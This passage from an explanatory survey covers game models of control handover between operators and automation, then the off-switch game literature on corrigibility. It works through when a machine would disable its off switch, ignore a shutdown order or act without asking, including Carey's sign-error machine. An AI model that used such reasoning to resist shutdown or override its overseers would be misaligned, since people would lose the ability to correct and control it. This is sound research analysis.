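If the automation is in control, an unasked takeover costs h and saves pG on average. It is therefore better than doing nothing if G is at least h/p. If the automation asks as well, this costs a further a and saves the remaining (1 − p)G, which is worthwhile if G exceeds a/(1 − p). The published conditions follow from these comparisons:

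- **Override:** the operator takes over unasked if G is at least h/p and at most a/(1 − p).
- **Agreed handover:** the automation asks and the operator takes over if G exceeds a/(1 − p).
- **No action:** the automation keeps control if G is below h/p and no more than a/(1 − p).

The parties share one objective, so they don't need to randomise. But the conditions don't compare an agreed handover with doing nothing. Suppose h is 0.35, a is 0.2, p is 0.4 and G is 0.4. Since a/(1 − p) is 0.33, the conditions prescribe a handover, which incurs a loss of 0.55 to avoid a loss of 0.4. Doing nothing and handing over are both Nash equilibria here, but doing nothing gives the smaller loss. A shared objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the parties will settle on the better equilibrium.

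Banik and Hovakimyan used the same charges in a 30-step numerical example. The operator removes 9 per cent of the error per step and the automation 6 per cent, but the running cost is 20 per cent higher with the operator in control. They report that at p = 0.4, the operator hands control to the automation and never takes it back. At p = 0.55, the early choices alternate, but an operator who gains control keeps it until near the end. At p = 0.7, the operator takes control at the start.

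These results are doubtful, because the paper's formulas for linear machines reverse the sign of G when the automation holds control. If the final state has the same costs as the earlier ones, the general conditions give almost the opposite result at p = 0.4. The automation should hand over if it has control during roughly the first two thirds of the run, and an operator in control should keep it throughout. Near the end, the automation's lower running cost gives it an advantage of at most about 0.15, which is too small to offset the handover cost of 0.55.

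The same formulas underlie a simulated drive along a straight road, a left-hand curve and another straight. The assumed p rises from 0.1 to 0.8 as the vehicle enters the curve, then falls again. With one set of costs the automation steers for much of the route, including the curve, and with another the operator steers for most of it, so neither result is good evidence about who should steer through the curve.

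### When the objectives differ

Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that p may reflect a mismatch between the two parties' objectives, and that it would be 1 if those objectives were perfectly aligned. In a second version of the game, they set p to 1, give each party its own costs, and look for a potential function, as in the design of the operated arm.

When the automation holds control, a potential always exists, because the operator's action alone decides who steers next. She takes over if her own saving is at least h. When the operator holds control, a potential exists only if both parties put the same value on G. They must agree on who should steer and how much it matters, but they may disagree about anything that does not depend on who steers, such as the cost of a claim.

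This excludes the conflict in the one-step example, where G is 3 for the operator and −4 for the automation. That game still has an equilibrium, in which the operator refuses to hand over control, but we cannot use the potential to find it. The method therefore covers only a mild kind of misalignment.

### Whether an override will succeed

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, return to a fully shared objective, so the operator and the controller no longer disagree about what they want. They redefine p as the chance that an attempted override succeeds, given interface delays and the rules of arbitration. They acknowledge that the shared objective makes the game equivalent to a joint planning problem.

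The main addition is a threshold for unasked overrides. The range from h/p to a/(1 − p) is empty unless p is at least

p\* = h/(h + a)

When h is 0.35 and a is 0.2, p\* is 0.636. In a 40-step example, overrides were worthwhile only when p was about 0.68 or higher, because G also has to fall within the range. At p = 0.9, they were worthwhile in 32 of the 40 steps.

Below the threshold, the team does better if the automation stays in control or prompts the operator to take over. Such a prompt depends on the automation detecting that it is performing badly. MCAS, acting on a false sensor reading, would have had no basis for issuing one. A low p is therefore not a reason to omit an override, since the operator may need one most when the automation's estimate of G is wrong.

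*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) uses the same framework but instead treats p as the operator's propensity to override. It also extends the threshold to machines with several state variables, where an override may be worthwhile only in some states. The table gives the costs from one simulation in each paper. The lane-keeping figures are worst-case cost coefficients, and the altitude figures are averages over 1,000 simulated descents of a quadrotor drone.

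| Policy | Lane keeping | Altitude control |
|---|---|---|
| Automation always in control | 270.19 | 45.6 |
| Operator always in control | 222.54 | 43.2 |
| Switching at fixed intervals | 230.20 | – |
| Operator takes over when the error is large | – | 55.3 |
| Flip-Team, automation starts lane keeping | 219.79 | 40.5 |

In lane keeping, Flip-Team's total cost was 19 per cent lower than with the automation left in control, but only about 1 per cent lower than with the operator left in control. Most of the gain over automation therefore came from the assumption that the operator steers better. The simulation also did not test overrides. Operator charges were twice the automation's, which puts p\* at 0.667. Because p was 0.6, below p\*, every worthwhile transfer was by agreement.

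In altitude control, p\* was 0.6, and p went from 0.3 to 0.7 and then to 0.4 during the three-second descent. Flip-Team's cost was 6 per cent lower than that of constant operator control, and it averaged 1.8 switches. The rule that reacted only to large errors did worse than never switching, because it did not account for the cost of a switch or the chance that the operator would intervene. However, Flip-Team had the advantage of being given the values of p in advance.

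The two meanings of p need different remedies. An engineer can repair an unreliable switch, but a reluctant operator may need an alert or a lighter workload. The model also applies the full h when an override does not happen, which makes sense if the operator tried and failed, but not if the operator never tried.

Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating p in practice from how often the operator overrides the automation when it has not asked for help. They suggest alerting an operator whose rate is too low, and treating a consistently high rate as a possible sign of too much intervention. But a low rate could also mean that the operator is satisfied with the automation, and a high rate could mean that the automation keeps making mistakes.

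### The nearest test with people

FlipDyn, Flip Co-op and Flip-Team have been tested only in calculations and simulations. Both Flip-Team papers leave experiments with human operators to future work.

The closest experiment used FlipIt, the cybersecurity game that inspired FlipDyn. Two players compete for a resource, earning points while they hold it and losing points each time they claim it. In *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game* (Nochenson and Grossklags, 2013), 310 people played six 20-second rounds online against a computer that claimed the resource at fixed intervals of one to five seconds. People did better with practice, though older players improved less. Prior knowledge of the computer's strategy also affected people's results.

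The experiment shows that people can learn to time their claims against a regular opponent. It does not show whether they would reach an equilibrium, because the computer never adapted to them. The experiment also involved no physical machine, and the computer was a rival, not an assistant. FlipIt still resembles a cockpit more closely than its successors do in one respect. Its players cannot continuously see who holds the resource, whereas FlipDyn assumes that both sides always know who is in control.

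## A machine that can refuse to be switched off

In the takeover games, the operator and the automation can have separate incentives to take control. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) examine whether a machine whose only aim is to serve a person would still stop that person from switching it off. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to do so, because it cannot achieve the objective while it is off.

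The machine in this model is designed to maximise the value of the outcome to the person, but it has incomplete information about that value. It has no target of its own, unlike a controller that steers against a driver. Conflict therefore comes from uncertainty, as in the knowledge conflicts of the basic model, and better information could end it.

### Acting, switching off or deferring

The machine is considering a single action, which is worth U to the person. (U is a payoff, so higher is better, unlike the cost functions used so far.) The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over its possible values. It has three options:

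- **Act.** The machine bypasses the off switch and carries out the action, which yields U.
- **Switch itself off.** This yields 0.
- **Defer.** The machine proposes the action and waits. The person either allows it, which yields U, or presses the switch, which yields 0.

Suppose the person never errs, and so presses the switch exactly when U is negative. Then, by the theorem, deferring is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better than both if the machine is uncertain whether U is positive or negative.

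Deferring to such a person yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. This is never less than U or 0, so its average is at least as high as the average from acting or from switching off. Deferring beats acting by the average loss the person prevents, and it beats switching off by the average gain the person allows. Both margins are positive if U can be positive or negative.

For example, suppose the action is worth +3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0 on average, and switching off yields 0. A person who never errs allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring yields 1.8 on average.

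Deferring has this advantage only because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning operated the switch half the time, waiting would yield 0.5, and the machine would do better to disable the switch. A machine that is certain of U also gains nothing from the person's decision. If the person never errs, the machine does equally well whether or not it defers. If it is sure the action is good, any chance that the person will mistakenly shut it down is a reason to act without waiting.

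### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability e. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring yields

0.6 × 3 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 2 × e = 1.8 − 2.6e

This is less than the 1.0 from acting when e is above about 0.31. That limit depends heavily on how confident the machine is. The table shows the limit for different values of the machine's belief, with the payoffs fixed at +3 and −2.

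| Machine's belief that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which the machine stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.50 | 0.90 | 39% |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 31% |
| 90% | 2.50 | 2.70 | 7% |
| 99% | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.7% |

When the machine stops deferring, it switches itself off in the first row and acts in the others. A machine that is 99 per cent sure will defer only to someone who errs less than about once in 150 decisions.

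Designers would sometimes want a machine that can refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also warn against making machines more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Suppose an action is 99 per cent likely to be good, but the designer programs the machine to assign it a probability of 50 per cent. The machine will then defer to a person who errs 30 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 2.07 instead of the 2.95 it would get by acting directly.

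Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. The machine's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case. (The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in its last term, but the proof has the right one.)

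The machine has a reason to bypass a person who stops too many good actions, but not one who only allows too many bad ones. If the person wrongly stops good actions at a rate e₁ and wrongly allows bad ones at a rate e₂, deferring yields 1.8(1 − e₁) − 0.8e₂ in the example. When the person never allows a bad action, the machine acts without deferring once e₁ exceeds 0.44. When the person never stops a good action, deferring never yields less than acting, even if the person approves everything.

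To treat the off-switch problem as a game between rational players, Wängberg and colleagues represent a person who errs as one who sometimes tries to minimise their own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive. The calculations still work, because with two options every mistake means choosing the worse one, but the representation does not explain why people err. Benavoli and colleagues instead assume that people's comparisons are noisy, so people err more often when the options are close in utility. The machine in their model learns a person's utility from past choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. They again find that the machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

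### Listening without obeying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) objects that deferring is different from learning, because a machine that defers gives up the option of hearing the person's answer and then ignoring it.

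In Neth's example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once yields 40 on average, while asking Alice and following her answer yields 40.5 if her answer is perfectly reliable. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, because of a noisy line or self-deception, the assistant does better to book without asking. If it is misleading 2 per cent of the time, an assistant free to choose after hearing her answer would book the hotel even if she said no.

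One reply is that a machine should not defer to someone whose answers are less reliable than its own judgement. Neth accepts this for a machine with sensible prior beliefs. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect people when designers cannot write down the right objective, and the right prior beliefs are presumably just as hard to specify. If those beliefs are wrong, a machine could be confident, reason correctly and still override a person who was right.

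Even the argument that a machine will listen to its operator needs strong assumptions, namely that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid information that could mislead it. Neth concludes that assumptions strong enough to guarantee deference may not hold for real machines, while weaker ones guarantee little.

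### When the machine has the wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a programming error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's objective from the person's behaviour. Carey's machine can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely preferences the person has. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the machine value the −50 outcome at +54.

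The faulty machine expects the risky action to be better whichever preference the person has. Under its model, an instruction to shut down can only be a mistake, so the machine carries on. In 5 per cent of games, it does this when the person has the harmful preference, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

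A machine that is hard-coded to obey the switch does much better. The person recommends the safe action, then shuts down any machine that ignores the recommendation. In nine games out of ten this yields 1, and in the tenth it yields 0, for an average of 0.9.

But hard-coding fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works. A large reward for shutting down makes even a machine that works correctly switch itself off. In one version, Carey sets the reward for shutting down equal to the machine's expected reward for continuing once it has reached the switch. The machine then leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would slightly reduce its total reward, and avoids it if doing so would slightly increase that reward, for instance because it could use the switch's parts for something else.

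A defender of the original approach could answer that Carey's machine is too certain, because it rules out a sign error. If it put the chance of a sign error at 10 per cent and assumed that people slip at most once in a hundred instructions, an order to shut down would raise that chance to well over 80 per cent, and the machine would obey. Carey replies that a machine would need such doubts about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. He argues instead for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it even when other parts of its program are wrong.

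### When each party knows something different

The person in the original game knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes that the person is rational, that the person and the machine share the same payoff, and that asking the person a question does not reduce it. In one of the paper's examples, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the machine knows whether the available code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives a payoff of 0.

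| Operating system | Payoff from running legacy code | Payoff from running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always defers, a person with version 1.0 expects −1 on average and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is then 1. The machine does best by running legacy code without asking and deferring only when the code is modern. This gains the payoff of 3 that a person with version 1.0 would have refused, and raises the average to 1.75.

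The machine thus bypasses a perfectly rational person for that person's benefit. If the machine could tell the person which code it had, the person could allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the machine could always defer. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that a party who knows everything the other knows can decide alone without loss.

Giving the person more, but still incomplete, information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always defers when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. Showing the person the full number raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but under the best plan the machine then runs one type of code without asking. Letting the machine send a limited set of messages can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases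 arise in practice. They also respond to the objection that bypassing the person is harmless if it maximises the payoff, noting that a payoff function may not capture everything the person wants.

Carey and Everitt (2023) derive a related condition in *Human Control*. They prove that a CIRL-type machine shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the machine knows what the person has observed and that the person does not ask for a shutdown when none is needed.

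### What a request tells the person

Whether deferring helps can also depend on what the person infers from being asked. In the main example of *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors detect a collapsed bracket that the operator cannot see. For an operator who cares about such accidents, taking the item is worth −840 if the bracket is broken and +430 if it is sound. This operator puts the chance of a broken bracket at 30 per cent, so expects a value of +49 and would approve the action.

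Asking carries a penalty of 100. If the operator treats a request as routine, asking changes nothing, so the robot proceeds and the stack will probably fall. The robot and operator can avoid this failure if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then learns of the hazard from the request and stops the grasp. The robot should then ask whenever the chance that the operator cares about such accidents exceeds 100/840, or about 12 per cent, however rare the hazards are.

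The robot in this model can only act or ask. In the original game, it could also switch itself off, and it would do so, preventing the accident, if it was sure enough that the operator would object. Tong's result is still a difficulty for the original theorem, under which the robot should always defer, because a request made every time gives the operator no information.

Operators can also learn from experience. With the probabilities in Tong's example, one hazardous grasp is always enough to make the operator willing to intervene next time, but nine times in ten that grasp topples a stack or drops an item. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though the operator will ignore the first request. If the operator knows the robot's rule and updates their beliefs afterwards, they will heed the second request.

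### Repeated decisions and costly questions

A machine that expects to make more decisions loses more by being off. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) considers a machine that has 100 rounds to propose actions. If the person responds to the first proposal by telling the machine to shut down, it learns that this action was bad, but it may have another idea. In the +3 and −2 example, a second idea with the same odds is worth another 1.8 if the machine stays on to propose it, so the machine skips the round instead of shutting down.

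Adding a third reply, "wait", fixes this problem. It lets the person reject one proposal while keeping the machine available for others, so an instruction to shut down then means that no other proposal is worth hearing. Freedman and Gleave also note that the machine that disobeys still does not carry out the rejected action, so the failure is less dangerous than it sounds.

Questions also take the person's time. In the example, deferring to a reliable person is worth 0.8 more than acting, so the machine asks only if the value of the time a question takes is less than that. If the machine is 99 per cent confident in its action, the limit is 0.02. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless, but one that asked less often would sometimes act on a wrong guess. Asking about whole plans would save time, but people are more likely to misjudge a long plan than a single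 step.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their model. In their game, the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. If the machine could disable the switch and then learn U for itself without reducing its payoff, it would earn 1.8 in the example, the same as if it deferred to a person who never errs and more than if it deferred to one who does.

### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

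*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a more basic objection. The off-switch result applies only to a machine that already tries to maximise a human's utility, and building such a machine is an unsolved problem. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts changes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures, without proof, that machines usually treat their goals as settled. If so, the uncertainty that makes deferring worthwhile would often be missing.

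*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds deference into the machine's objective. The machine has five separate utility functions in strict order of priority: deferring to the person, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, limiting its impact on the world, and doing its task. No gain in a lower priority can make up for a loss in a higher one. Nayebi proves that such a machine accepts shutdown in a single-round version of the game that Garber and colleagues study, and extends the guarantees to several rounds.

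If the machine puts deference first, neither confidence in its action nor doubt about the person's judgement gives it a reason to bypass the switch. But it also defers to people who are often wrong. In the +3 and −2 example, deferring to someone who errs half the time yields 0.5, half of what the machine would achieve by acting.
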